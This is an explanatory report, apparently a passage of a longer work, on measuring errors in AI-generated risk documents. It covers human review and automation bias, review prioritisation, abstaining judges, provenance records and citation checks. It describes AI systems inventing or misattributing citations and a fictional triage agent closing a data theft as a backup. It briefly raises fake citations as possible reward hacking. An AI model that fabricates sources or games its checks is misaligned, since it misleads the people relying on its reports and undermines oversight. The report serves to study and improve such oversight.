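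### Why reported cases cannot give an error rate

An error becomes a public case only if someone notices it, tells an outsider and the outsider publishes it. If E errors reach readers, and these three steps have probabilities a, b and c, the expected number of public cases is

E × a × b × c

If people notice half of all errors and report half of those, and the press covers every report, then ten public cases imply about 40 errors. If people notice one in ten errors and report one in ten of those, and the press covers half the reports, the same ten cases imply about 2,000. Counting the public cases more carefully would not show which estimate is closer.

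Errors that reviewers catch before publication are also missing from the public record, because firms have no reason to announce them. Public cases include only the failures of human review, so they can't show how well it works. Outsiders found the errors in the Big Four's reports, but that doesn't mean firms never find their own.

Outsiders can also discover some kinds of error much more easily than others. Anyone with a search engine can check whether a book exists, but only the fictional bank had the logs needed to discover that its triage agent had mistaken a data theft for a backup. The prominence of invented sources in the news is therefore weak evidence that invention is the most common error. In Qian's tests on threat reports, invented facts accounted for only about 1% of what the models extracted.

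Which errors become public also depends on where people look. GPTZero built an automated system to scan public reports from major consulting firms, so any errors it found would be in those firms' reports. An insurer's internal risk report could be just as inaccurate but would not appear in such a search.

Delays in discovering errors also distort trends. The errors in KPMG's report became public on 12 June 2026, more than seven months after publication. The AI Incident Database created its entry on 30 June but dated the incident October 2025. A chart of these incidents by the date they occurred would tend to fall in the most recent months, even if errors were becoming more common, because nobody has discovered the latest ones yet.

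To estimate an error rate, researchers need to know how many documents they checked and how many contained errors. Both counts exist for academic publishing. Raconteur cites a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in 56.9 of every 10,000 biomedical papers by early 2026, 12 times the rate in 2023. It also cites a study that found that 2% of citations were hallucinated in papers on the Social Science Research Network, a site where academics share their work.

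One of these rates counts papers and the other counts citations. If 2% of citations were false and these were spread at random, about 55% of papers with 40 references would contain at least one. False citations probably cluster in fewer papers than that, but the social science rate still looks far higher than the biomedical one. Differences in subject, pre-publication checks and the definition of a hallucinated citation could all contribute. Neither rate includes real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for, which were common in KPMG's report.

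### Measuring errors inside a firm

A trial inside a firm can reveal errors that outsiders would never see, but only if researchers count them. Westergård's trial of an AI assistant at Inclus instead collected participants' opinions of the risk register, so its results, like those of the finance survey, show what people believed, which may differ from the facts.

A bank could instead pick 200 AI-assisted documents at random from those it has already sent, and have staff check every claim against its source. If three documents contained a serious error, the estimated rate would be 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%. Because the documents had already passed the bank's review, this would measure the errors that the review missed. If the bank also recorded the errors that reviewers corrected in those 200 documents before sending them, it could estimate the share of errors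 that reviewers catch.

The second check will miss some errors too. One way to estimate how many is to have two people check the same documents without seeing each other's results. If the first finds 20 errors, the second finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the second person has found half of the first person's errors. If the second person also found about half of all the errors, the total would be

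20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about five would remain. This assumes that each person is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other has found it. In practice, both would probably notice a book that doesn't exist and overlook a subtle mistake in how a source was used, so more than five errors are likely to remain.

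## Experiments on human review of AI output

Researchers running an experiment know which outputs are wrong, often because they planted the errors, so they can count how many the reviewers catch. A bank can only roughly estimate the share its reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many errors its real documents contain. Most recent experiments tested doctors, but one large trial tested security analysts.

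### What a reviewer needs to catch an error

The triage agent at the fictional bank labelled a data theft as a misconfigured backup. A reviewer would have needed five things to catch the mistake:

- **A visible error.** Something has to look wrong. A large transfer at night looks much like a backup.
- **Independent evidence.** A reviewer who saw only the agent's empty search would probably have agreed with it. The server's own logs would have revealed the theft.
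- **Competence.** The reviewer has to know that the bank never sends backups to outside addresses.
- **Time.** Finding the right logs might take half an hour, and the next alert is already waiting.
- **Authority.** The reviewer has to be able to reject the label and reopen the alert.

A skilled analyst with plenty of time still can't find a theft in logs that she can't open.

People can doubt an AI's answer and still use it without checking. Analysis Group (2026) describes a literature review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey that separates scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (comparing it with other sources) and reliance (using it in a decision). The review covered consumers who ask chatbots about topics such as health and shopping, so it didn't measure how often professionals verify answers. But the distinction applies to professionals too.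 If a bank asks its staff whether they trust AI, it learns how sceptical they are but not whether they check the answers.

Organisations also choose when to review. Review before use can stop an error, but it takes time for every output. Reviewing a random sample afterwards takes less time and provides an estimate of the error rate, but it doesn't catch errors in the other outputs. Reviewers can also monitor the system as it works and stop it if necessary. This suits agents that act on their own, as long as someone can notice the harm and reverse it in time. At the fictional bank, reviewing a sample might have revealed the theft weeks later, if at all. Someone monitoring the agent might have noticed that it kept closing alerts after empty searches.

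### A trial with security analysts

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested an AI agent made by his employer, Microsoft. The agent sorts emails that staff have reported as phishing. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 real emails as malicious or not. Of these analysts, 52 worked without AI, 56 saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for it, and 59 got the emails in the agent's order of priority but didn't know that an AI was involved.

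The agent had made no errors on these emails, so Bono planted two in each set of 25, making the agent appear to call one phishing email harmless and one harmless email malicious. Bono told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were correct. The table shows how often analysts got each kind of email wrong.

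| Email and agent's verdict | Wrong without AI | Wrong with verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, wrongly called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 48% | 54% |
| Phishing, correctly called malicious | 18% | 12% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 35% | 14% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows are statistically significant. Analysts relied on the agent when it called an email harmless, but they didn't simply approve its "malicious" verdicts. Relying on the "harmless" verdicts made analysts more accurate when the agent was right and much less accurate when it was wrong.

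In the real product, the agent closes the emails it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. Bono calculated how well this arrangement would work with an agent whose precision and recall were both 80%. Analyst and agent together had a precision of 88%, better than the agent alone (80%) or analysts alone (42%). Their recall was 70%, compared with 80% for the agent and 79% for the analysts, though the difference from the analysts was not significant. Recall fell below the agent's because the analysts rejected 12% of the phishing emails that it had correctly flagged:

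0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.70

The arrangement also saved time. Bono estimates that if 20% of the emails were malicious, analysts would find about three times as many phishing emails per minute as they did without AI. If 30% were malicious, the agent would remove fewer emails from the queue, and analysts would find 2.0 to 2.6 times as many per minute as without AI.

Bono concludes that having analysts check the "harmless" verdicts has little benefit because they tend to agree with the agent, but by his own figures they still caught 54% of the phishing emails that the agent had missed. If they reviewed all 25 emails, recall would rise from 70% to about 81%. In each set, they would have to read 20 more emails and would raise between two and three more false alarms, or about five for each extra phishing email caught. A team that fears a missed attack far more than a false alarm might accept that.

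### How often professionals follow wrong advice

The largest effect comes from an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong and 79.7% when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 45.5% and 82.3%.

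Other experiments report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample. Wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help turned a wrong diagnosis into a correct one in 9.1% of 5,264 readings and did the reverse in 0.6%.

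The pathology percentages are not comparable with the 46% in Bono's trial because they are shares of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, whereas Bono's figure is a share of the cases in which it was wrong. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers accept half of its errors, only 2.5% of all cases go wrong because of it, so the overall figure can be low even when reviewers miss many of the AI's errors.

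*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counted only cases with wrong advice, on easy identification tasks. Cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed the wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, and members of the public 18.2%. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), found much weaker automation bias when experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many earlier studies found strong effects because they paid online workers who had no reason to check carefully. That can't be the whole explanation, since Bono's analysts were professionals doing a familiar task, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

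Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosis worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, while those given deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't establish whether the faulty advice was worse than none.

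In the experiment closest to underwriting, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran for the European Commission, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This kind of error may be nearly invisible to a reviewer, because a single refused loan can look reasonable and the discrimination appears only across many decisions. Interviews also showed that professionals lacked clear guidance on when to override the AI.

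Reviewers can also reject sound advice, as Bono's analysts did with 12% of the correctly flagged phishing emails. Gies Business (2026) describes two experiments on auditors who resist AI-supported advice to cope with changing demands on their skills. To counter this resistance, the researchers first had some of the auditors write about their strongest professional skills.

### Whether people and AI together do better than either

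A reviewer improves on the AI only if they correct more outputs than they spoil. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 outputs are right. A reviewer who fixes 60% of the 50 errors corrects 30 outputs. If the same reviewer wrongly changes 4% of the 950 correct outputs, they spoil 38, and the bank would have been better off without the review. The more accurate the AI, the more harm a given rate of wrong changes does, because there are more correct outputs to spoil.

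Doctors in several trials did better with AI than without it but no better than the AI alone. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors questions about skin disease. The doctors answered, saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the study's counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

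In 94% of the decisions, either the doctor's first answer or CORA's was right, so doctors who could always tell which to trust would have been more accurate than either CORA or doctors working alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026), summarising other medical research, likewise reports that doctors with LLMs do better on average than doctors alone for several kinds of diagnosis, but don't automatically outperform the LLM. In Bono's trial, analysts working with the agent clearly beat both the agent and analysts alone on precision, at 88%, but not on other measures. Analysts alone raised many false alarms and the agent raised few, so there were few harmless emails that both would flag.

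These results don't mean that banks should drop human review. In these trials, the AI was already very good at the tasks, and the doctors had much the same information as the AI. A reviewer at a bank may have information that the AI lacks, such as the backup schedule.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

An AI's explanation might help a reviewer find a flaw in its reasoning, or make a wrong answer more convincing. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 radiologists who each diagnosed 20 cases. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no AI. A diagnosis with little or no explanation added 5.0 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

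The list also made radiologists more likely to accept wrong advice. When GPT-4's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list adopted that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning.

Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may come from more accurate advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a plain answer. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from the reasoning when they looked only at cases in which all the formats were equally right or equally wrong. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference.

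Sources can mislead reviewers too. In 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought a source did. These numbers are small. The doctors' own ratings also determined the groups, so the second group may contain harder questions.

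Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared explanations for security alerts. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts with AI recommendations. Their accuracy was:

- 65% with a bar showing the AI's confidence
- 71% with a short written reason
- 78% with a statement of what would change the recommendation
- 82% with the confidence bar and an optional written reason

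Novices tended to accept the written reasons uncritically. The study is small, its author works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, and it had no group without AI. It also doesn't give separate results for wrong recommendations, so reviewers might have scored higher without catching more of the AI's errors.

A warning about a particular output looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors assessed six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the accuracy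 figure. Errors are much rarer in most real work than in this trial, so a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms.

Another idea is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found no significant benefit in overall scores. Of 70 US doctors, those who answered first and then consulted the AI scored 82%, and those who used the AI from the start scored 85%. Doctors without AI scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87% or 90% (the paper gives both figures).

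Both findings can be true because, when an AI is usually right, people who rely on it less will avoid some of its errors but also miss some of its correct answers. The AI's opinion may also not have been independent of the doctors'. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, and Everett and colleagues saw signs that this influenced its analysis even though they had instructed it to work independently. A bank that wants an independent second opinion should also keep the reviewer's view out of the AI's prompt.

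*Trusting the Tool* also cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to check. An explanation that names a log entry that the reviewer can check can therefore be more useful than a well-written paragraph.

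### Choosing which outputs to check

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers have time to check 200 and notice 80% of the errors in the outputs they check. The number of errors they catch is

outputs checked × error rate among them × share noticed

If the reviewers choose the 200 outputs at random, 5% of them, or 10, are wrong. The reviewers catch 80% of those, so they find 8 errors and the other 42 remain. If the bank can rank the outputs so that the error rate among those checked triples to 15%, the reviewers catch 24. Of the 26 errors that remain, 20 are in outputs that nobody checked and 6 are in outputs that a reviewer approved.

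| Situation | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, 80% noticed | 8 | 42 |
| Ranking triples the error rate, 80% noticed | 24 | 26 |
| Ranking triples the error rate, 54% noticed | 16 | 34 |
| All 50 errors are among the 200 checked, 80% noticed | 40 | 10 |

Bono's analysts caught 54% of the wrongly cleared phishing emails. If reviewers are that inclined to agree with the AI, a good ranking loses a third of its value.

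The ranking could use agreement between repeated answers, which helped somewhat with threat reports. Asking a model to review its own decisions is riskier, because in triage it introduced more errors than it corrected.

The output most likely to be wrong isn't always the one most worth checking. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by

r × c × h / q

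where r is the estimated risk that the output is wrong, c is how easily a reviewer could correct it, h is the harm it would do and q is the cost of checking it.

For example, a loss scenario might have a 60% chance of being wrong but take two hours to check and be very hard to correct (c = 0.1). A figure in a table might have a 20% chance of being wrong but take ten minutes to check and be easy to correct from the accounts (c = 1). If both errors would do the same harm, the scenario scores 0.6 × 0.1 / 120 = 0.0005 and the figure scores 0.2 × 1 / 10 = 0.02. Checking the figure is therefore worth 40 times as much per minute, although the scenario is three times as likely to be wrong.

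Park and colleagues tested the idea on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors. Limited to 144 checks, they selected answers either by risk alone or by the full formula. Nearly every answer selected by either method was wrong, but the evidence provided was enough to correct only about 43 of those selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by the formula.

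The formula selected 93% of the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. The errors left unchecked were therefore more serious on average, and the share of total harm that remained rose from 55% to 67%. This could be a bad trade-off for a risk team. A reviewer who can't correct an unsupported scenario can still delete it or send it to an expert, but the study's main measure doesn't count either action as a benefit.

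In most real work, far fewer than half of the answers are wrong. When Park and colleagues reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, as in the example of 1,000 outputs, both rankings selected about 84% of the errors. Ranking by risk left 63% uncorrected, and the formula left 55%. The study had no human reviewers, and its values for harm and ease of correction are assumptions. Raising the assumed ease of correction by 0.2 erased the formula's advantage. A bank would have to estimate these values from its own reviews.

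### Letting the system abstain

Reviewers would have less to check if software could reliably settle the easy cases. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a method for this, in which one LLM judges whether another's answer to a factual question is correct:

1. The judge gives a verdict from memory, and software calculates how uncertain it is. If the uncertainty is below a set threshold, the system accepts the verdict.
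2. Otherwise, the system searches the web, and the judge gives a new verdict based on what it finds. The system accepts this verdict if its uncertainty is below a second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person.

To set the thresholds, the researchers run the system on cases with known answers. They count the errors among the accepted verdicts and calculate a 95% upper confidence limit for the true error rate. Then they choose the thresholds that accept the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target.

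Suppose a bank wants at most 5% of accepted verdicts to be wrong. In its test cases, one pair of thresholds accepts 400 verdicts, of which 12 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, and the upper limit is about 4.8%, so the thresholds pass. With 13 errors, the limit would be just above 5% and the thresholds would fail.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The test cases and future cases are independent and come from the same population. A new type of attack would break this assumption.
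- The thresholds are fixed in advance. In practice, the method tries many pairs and picks the best, which can make the limit look safer than it is. Badshah and colleagues also offer a stricter version that corrects for this.
- Web searches keep returning equally good evidence. When the researchers repeated the searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but the error rates stayed below their targets.
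- The known answers are right. In the main experiments, another LLM decided whether each answer matched the reference.

The guarantee also applies to the average error rate across all accepted verdicts, which may not be what a bank cares about most. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a judge that called every output correct would meet a 10% error target, just as a triage system that closes every alert can look accurate. A bank should also measure the error rate among the outputs the judge approves and how many wrong outputs it rejects.

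A strict target leaves most outputs for people to review. With a 5% target, no judge accepted more than 21% of the cases in any of the four sets of questions. At that rate, reviewers with time for 200 of 1,000 outputs would receive at least 790. Looser targets and web search both greatly increased the share of cases accepted. With a 20% target, one judge accepted 7% of one set of questions from memory and 82% when it could search the web. All the judges were small models, so stronger ones might accept more.

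### Whether review only shifts the blame

A bank analyst who has to approve 400 closed alerts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If one turns out to be a data theft, she is recorded as having approved it, although she had no realistic chance of catching it. Such review protects the managers who designed the process more than it protects customers. The experiments support this objection to human review, because skilled and well-motivated people missed many errors when the AI's advice was wrong. The EU Policy Lab draws a similar conclusion and argues that organisations should design the whole system to catch errors rather than rely on individual judgement alone.

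One response is to give reviewers narrower tasks. A reviewer asked "Is this incident report correct?" has no obvious place to start, but asking "Which log entry shows that the file was encrypted?" would have exposed the false claim at the fictional bank. In *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026) used 13 published guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners to draw up a checklist for security reports. It covers, for example, whether a report states its assumptions and whether its next actions are concrete. They designed it for LLMs evaluating reports, so someone would still have to test whether it helps people catch more errors.

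Banks can also plant errors in the review queue, as Bono did, and remove them before anyone uses the outputs. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The planted errors must resemble real ones, including subtle ones such as misused sources, or the estimate will be too high.

A measured catch rate makes it harder to blame the reviewer for missed errors. If the rate falls from 80% to 50% when the daily load doubles, the load is the likely cause, and managers can reduce it. They can also calculate in advance how many errors will get through, such as the 26 in the example above, so if they go ahead anyway, they have accepted those errors.

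## Provenance records and the tests of them

A provenance record states where a claim came from. Without one, a reviewer cannot find out which log entry shows that a file was encrypted. The word "provenance" also has another common meaning, and a bank that confuses the two could buy a product that does not help with its risk reports.

### Labels on content and records of evidence

In discussions of deepfakes, provenance usually means a label that shows how a file was made. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that follows the standard attaches signed information to an image, video or document, including whether AI generated the file and which programs edited it. An insurer could use these labels to help check photographs of a damaged car.

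These labels don't show whether a claim has any support. At the fictional bank, an accurate "written by AI" label on the incident log wouldn't show whether the stolen file was encrypted, and an accurate label on a dashboard made entirely by people wouldn't show that four business units were missing. Risk analysis therefore mainly needs the other kind of provenance, a record that traces each claim or figure to its evidence.

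### What to put in the record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general model for provenance records, in 2013. It describes the history of a piece of data using entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a survey, a table or a single figure. An activity is a step that uses or produces entities, such as a calculation. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for the result. The record also links each entity to the ones it came from, so a reader can trace a figure back step by step.

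For a risk report, a usable record needs six fields:

| Field | What to write down | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Source and passage | The document, page and sentence or table cell | Invented sources and real ones that don't contain the claim |
| Date | When the source came out, and when its authors collected the data | Old data in a new report |
| Transformation | Each extraction, conversion, calculation or filled gap | Wrong totals and estimates that look like reports |
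| Model version and prompt | The exact model, its settings and the full question | Ambiguous questions and results that nobody can reproduce |
| Assumptions | Anything the figure depends on that the source doesn't establish | A mild outcome that depends on encryption |
| Reviewer and change | Who checked the figure, against what, and what they changed | Approval without a check |

The prompt is easy to leave out of a provenance record, but without the prompt nobody could have traced the low ransom estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's study to an ambiguous question.

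As with the ledger in the AIDA triage system, nobody should be able to rewrite the record afterwards.

### Tracing a loss figure to an old survey

Suppose the fictional bank's board report for November 2026 states that a leak of customer data would cost £2.4 million. The record behind the figure looks like this, starting from the report:

| Entity | Date | Activity | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board report: £2.4 million | November 2026 | Copied the figure from the risk register | Risk manager |
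| Risk register: £2.4 million | September 2026 | Multiplied 60,000 customer records by £40 | Analyst |
| Extracted figure: £40 per record | September 2026 | Took the figure from page 12 of a consultancy's report | LLM, checked by the analyst |
| Consultancy's report: £40 per record | 2025 | Quoted a survey | Consultancy |
| Survey: £40 per record | 2019, about leaks in 2017 and 2018 | Averaged the answers of 45 retailers | Survey company |

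The board is looking at what leaks cost retailers eight or nine years ago, even though nobody in this chain made a mistake in copying or arithmetic. The LLM extracted the right number, and the analyst confirmed that it was on page 12. A record that stopped at the consultancy's 2025 report would have hidden the age of the data, because the report seems recent enough.

If the analyst then found a 2026 survey of banks that reported a cost of £65 per record, the estimate would rise by 63% to 60,000 × £65 = £3.9 million. The bank could also follow the links forward from the old survey to find every other scenario that used it.

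The same links can reveal when sources that agree are not independent. If the register also cited a magazine article that gave £40 per record, the figure would seem to have two independent sources, but it would have only one if the article had taken its number from the 2019 survey.

### How US intelligence agencies record their sources

Intelligence analysts have long had a similar problem, since they combine sources of uneven quality into estimates for readers who have little time to check them. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets rules for this in *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), a directive that replaced a 2007 version.

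Under ICD 206, analysts add a numbered note whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The note gives the originator, title, date and any page number, and should point to the most original source in a usable form. The fictional bank's analyst would therefore have had to cite the survey rather than the consultancy. Analysts must also describe a source's quality when it matters to a judgement, or when the information is much older than the publication that contains it.

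Under ICD 206, analysts list background reading separately from the sources that support a judgement. A similar rule might help with threat reports, where LLMs often treat background as evidence. ODNI also strongly encourages a short summary of the sources as a whole, covering their weaknesses, which ones matter most and where they conflict.

A companion directive on reasoning, ICD 203 (ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, 2015), requires analysts to separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, and to explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. It also assigns numerical ranges to words for probability. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers could confuse the chance of an event with the strength of the evidence for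 it.

In December 2024, ODNI added rules for AI-generated material in a standard, ICS 206-01. Federal News Network reports that it covers generative AI and classification models and replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. Pangea Research, which explains the standard for practitioners, notes that a model's results can change with its version, prompt or settings. Analysts must therefore describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. If a company resells data from elsewhere, the citation should also name the original owner and any changes the company made.

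Pangea Research describes this as treating AI tools as sources. That makes sense when a model identifies an object in a satellite image, because the identification is new information. An LLM that summarises a report is closer to a processing step, so a bank should cite the report as well as the model. Otherwise the provenance record could list only "GPT-5.5" as the source.

The directives are rules, and they provide no measurements of how many errors they prevent.

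### Three different tests of a citation

Researchers have tested citations written by AI in three ways, and passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another.

| Test | How to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up the source or open the link | Real sources that don't contain the claim |
| Support | Compare the claim with the cited passage | Sources that are wrong or out of date, and claims the model took from elsewhere |
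| Use | Change the documents and see whether the answer or citation changes | Sources that are wrong, and passages that the model used but misunderstood |

KPMG's citation about UBS, for example, passed the existence test but failed the support test. A model can pass the support test without using the source, by answering from its training data and then finding a passage that agrees. It could also use a source and still fail the test, if it wrongly applied a paragraph about a 2019 attack to an attack in 2026.

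### Whether the source exists

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in medical papers. They asked 26 models to supply the missing reference without web search, then searched four indexes for each title the models gave. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained an invented reference. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%.

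Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, 10.2%, partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it answered, it invented the reference 21.3% of the time. No model got the title, identifier, journal, year and authors all correct in more than 54.6% of its responses. Often the paper and first author were real, but the model had made up the other authors.

The test was harsh because 50 of the 69 missing references were fake in the published papers, so a suitable real paper may not always have existed. But people do give models similar tasks, as when Deloitte's staff asked AI to complete citations in their welfare report.

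Web search reduces invented references but doesn't eliminate them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web addresses cited by ten systems, most of which could search the web. Between 3% and 13% of the addresses didn't work and had no saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages. The paper counts these as invented, although the archive may have missed some real pages.

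Three models then received a tool for checking links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, and to below 1% for the other two. A bank could easily copy this improvement, but the tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the links, often because a site blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, repeatedly returned links that the tool had already rejected.

A failed search doesn't prove that a source is fake. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), software checked 40,840 citations against five databases and could not determine whether 35.4% of them were real. Academic indexes don't cover US court cases, for example. They also don't cover a bank's incident logs or supplier contracts, so a bank would need to search its own files for those.

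Another approach is to let a model cite only documents it has been given. *Paper Pilot* (2026) tested this rule on two models, and none of the 168 citations they produced under it were invented. Without the rule, GPT-4o mini wrote confident text on all 60 subtopics for which it had no source, and gave no citations. A check for fake citations would not have flagged that text, so a bank should also look for claims that have no citation.

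### Whether the source supports the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested research agents built on 14 models. The agents searched the web and wrote reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But an LLM judge found that the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%.

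Some of the claims that lowered these scores may have been true, because the judge also failed a claim if the page didn't mention it or the evidence was unclear. The software treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence without a link, including sentences it may not have been intended to support. People reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions while setting it up.

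More searching made the results worse, so a long list of sources is not a sign of a reliable report. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool use from 2 calls to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Nearly all the links still worked and were relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts from too many pages, but longer reports with more detailed claims could also explain part of the decline.

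Scores also depend on whether researchers count statements or whole answers. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues in which about 30% of statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. If an answer contained five statements, each with an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, the chance of at least one unsupported statement would be 83% (1 − 0.7⁵).

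A small study of reports on Android phone evidence counted valid citations and supported claims separately:

| Model | Valid citations | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 168 of 189 (89%) | 160 of 218 (73%) |
| Qwen | 145 of 189 (77%) | 179 of 225 (80%) |
| Llama | 0 of 135 (0%) | 85 of 144 (59%) |

These results, from *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting* (2026), cover only six reports, so they don't show how the models rank in general. But Llama made 85 claims that the evidence supported and gave no valid citations, so a reader would have had to find the evidence for each claim again.

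LLMs can help check whether a source supports a claim, though they miss subtle errors. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) altered real citations from US court documents. When an unrelated case replaced the cited one, the 14 model setups tested caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When only the page number changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the same topic.

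Using GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, the checker caught 60% of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly flagged 13% of the sound citations. If 100 of 1,000 citations pointed to the wrong page, it would catch 60 of them, miss 40 and flag 118 sound ones, so only about a third of its warnings would be right.

Word-for-word quotations are easier to check because ordinary software can confirm that the words appear in the source. They also avoid a problem in Qian's tests, where many extracted facts didn't match their cited evidence because the wording differed. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), most models could quote reliably, but three small ones left more than 40% of their medical claims without a quotation. Someone still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

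### Whether the model used the source

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) defines a faithful citation as one where the source supports the statement and the model relied on the source to produce it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5 7B:

1. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one passage for each sentence.
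2. The researchers copied four words from its answer into a passage that it had not cited for that sentence.
3. They asked the question again to see whether the citation moved.

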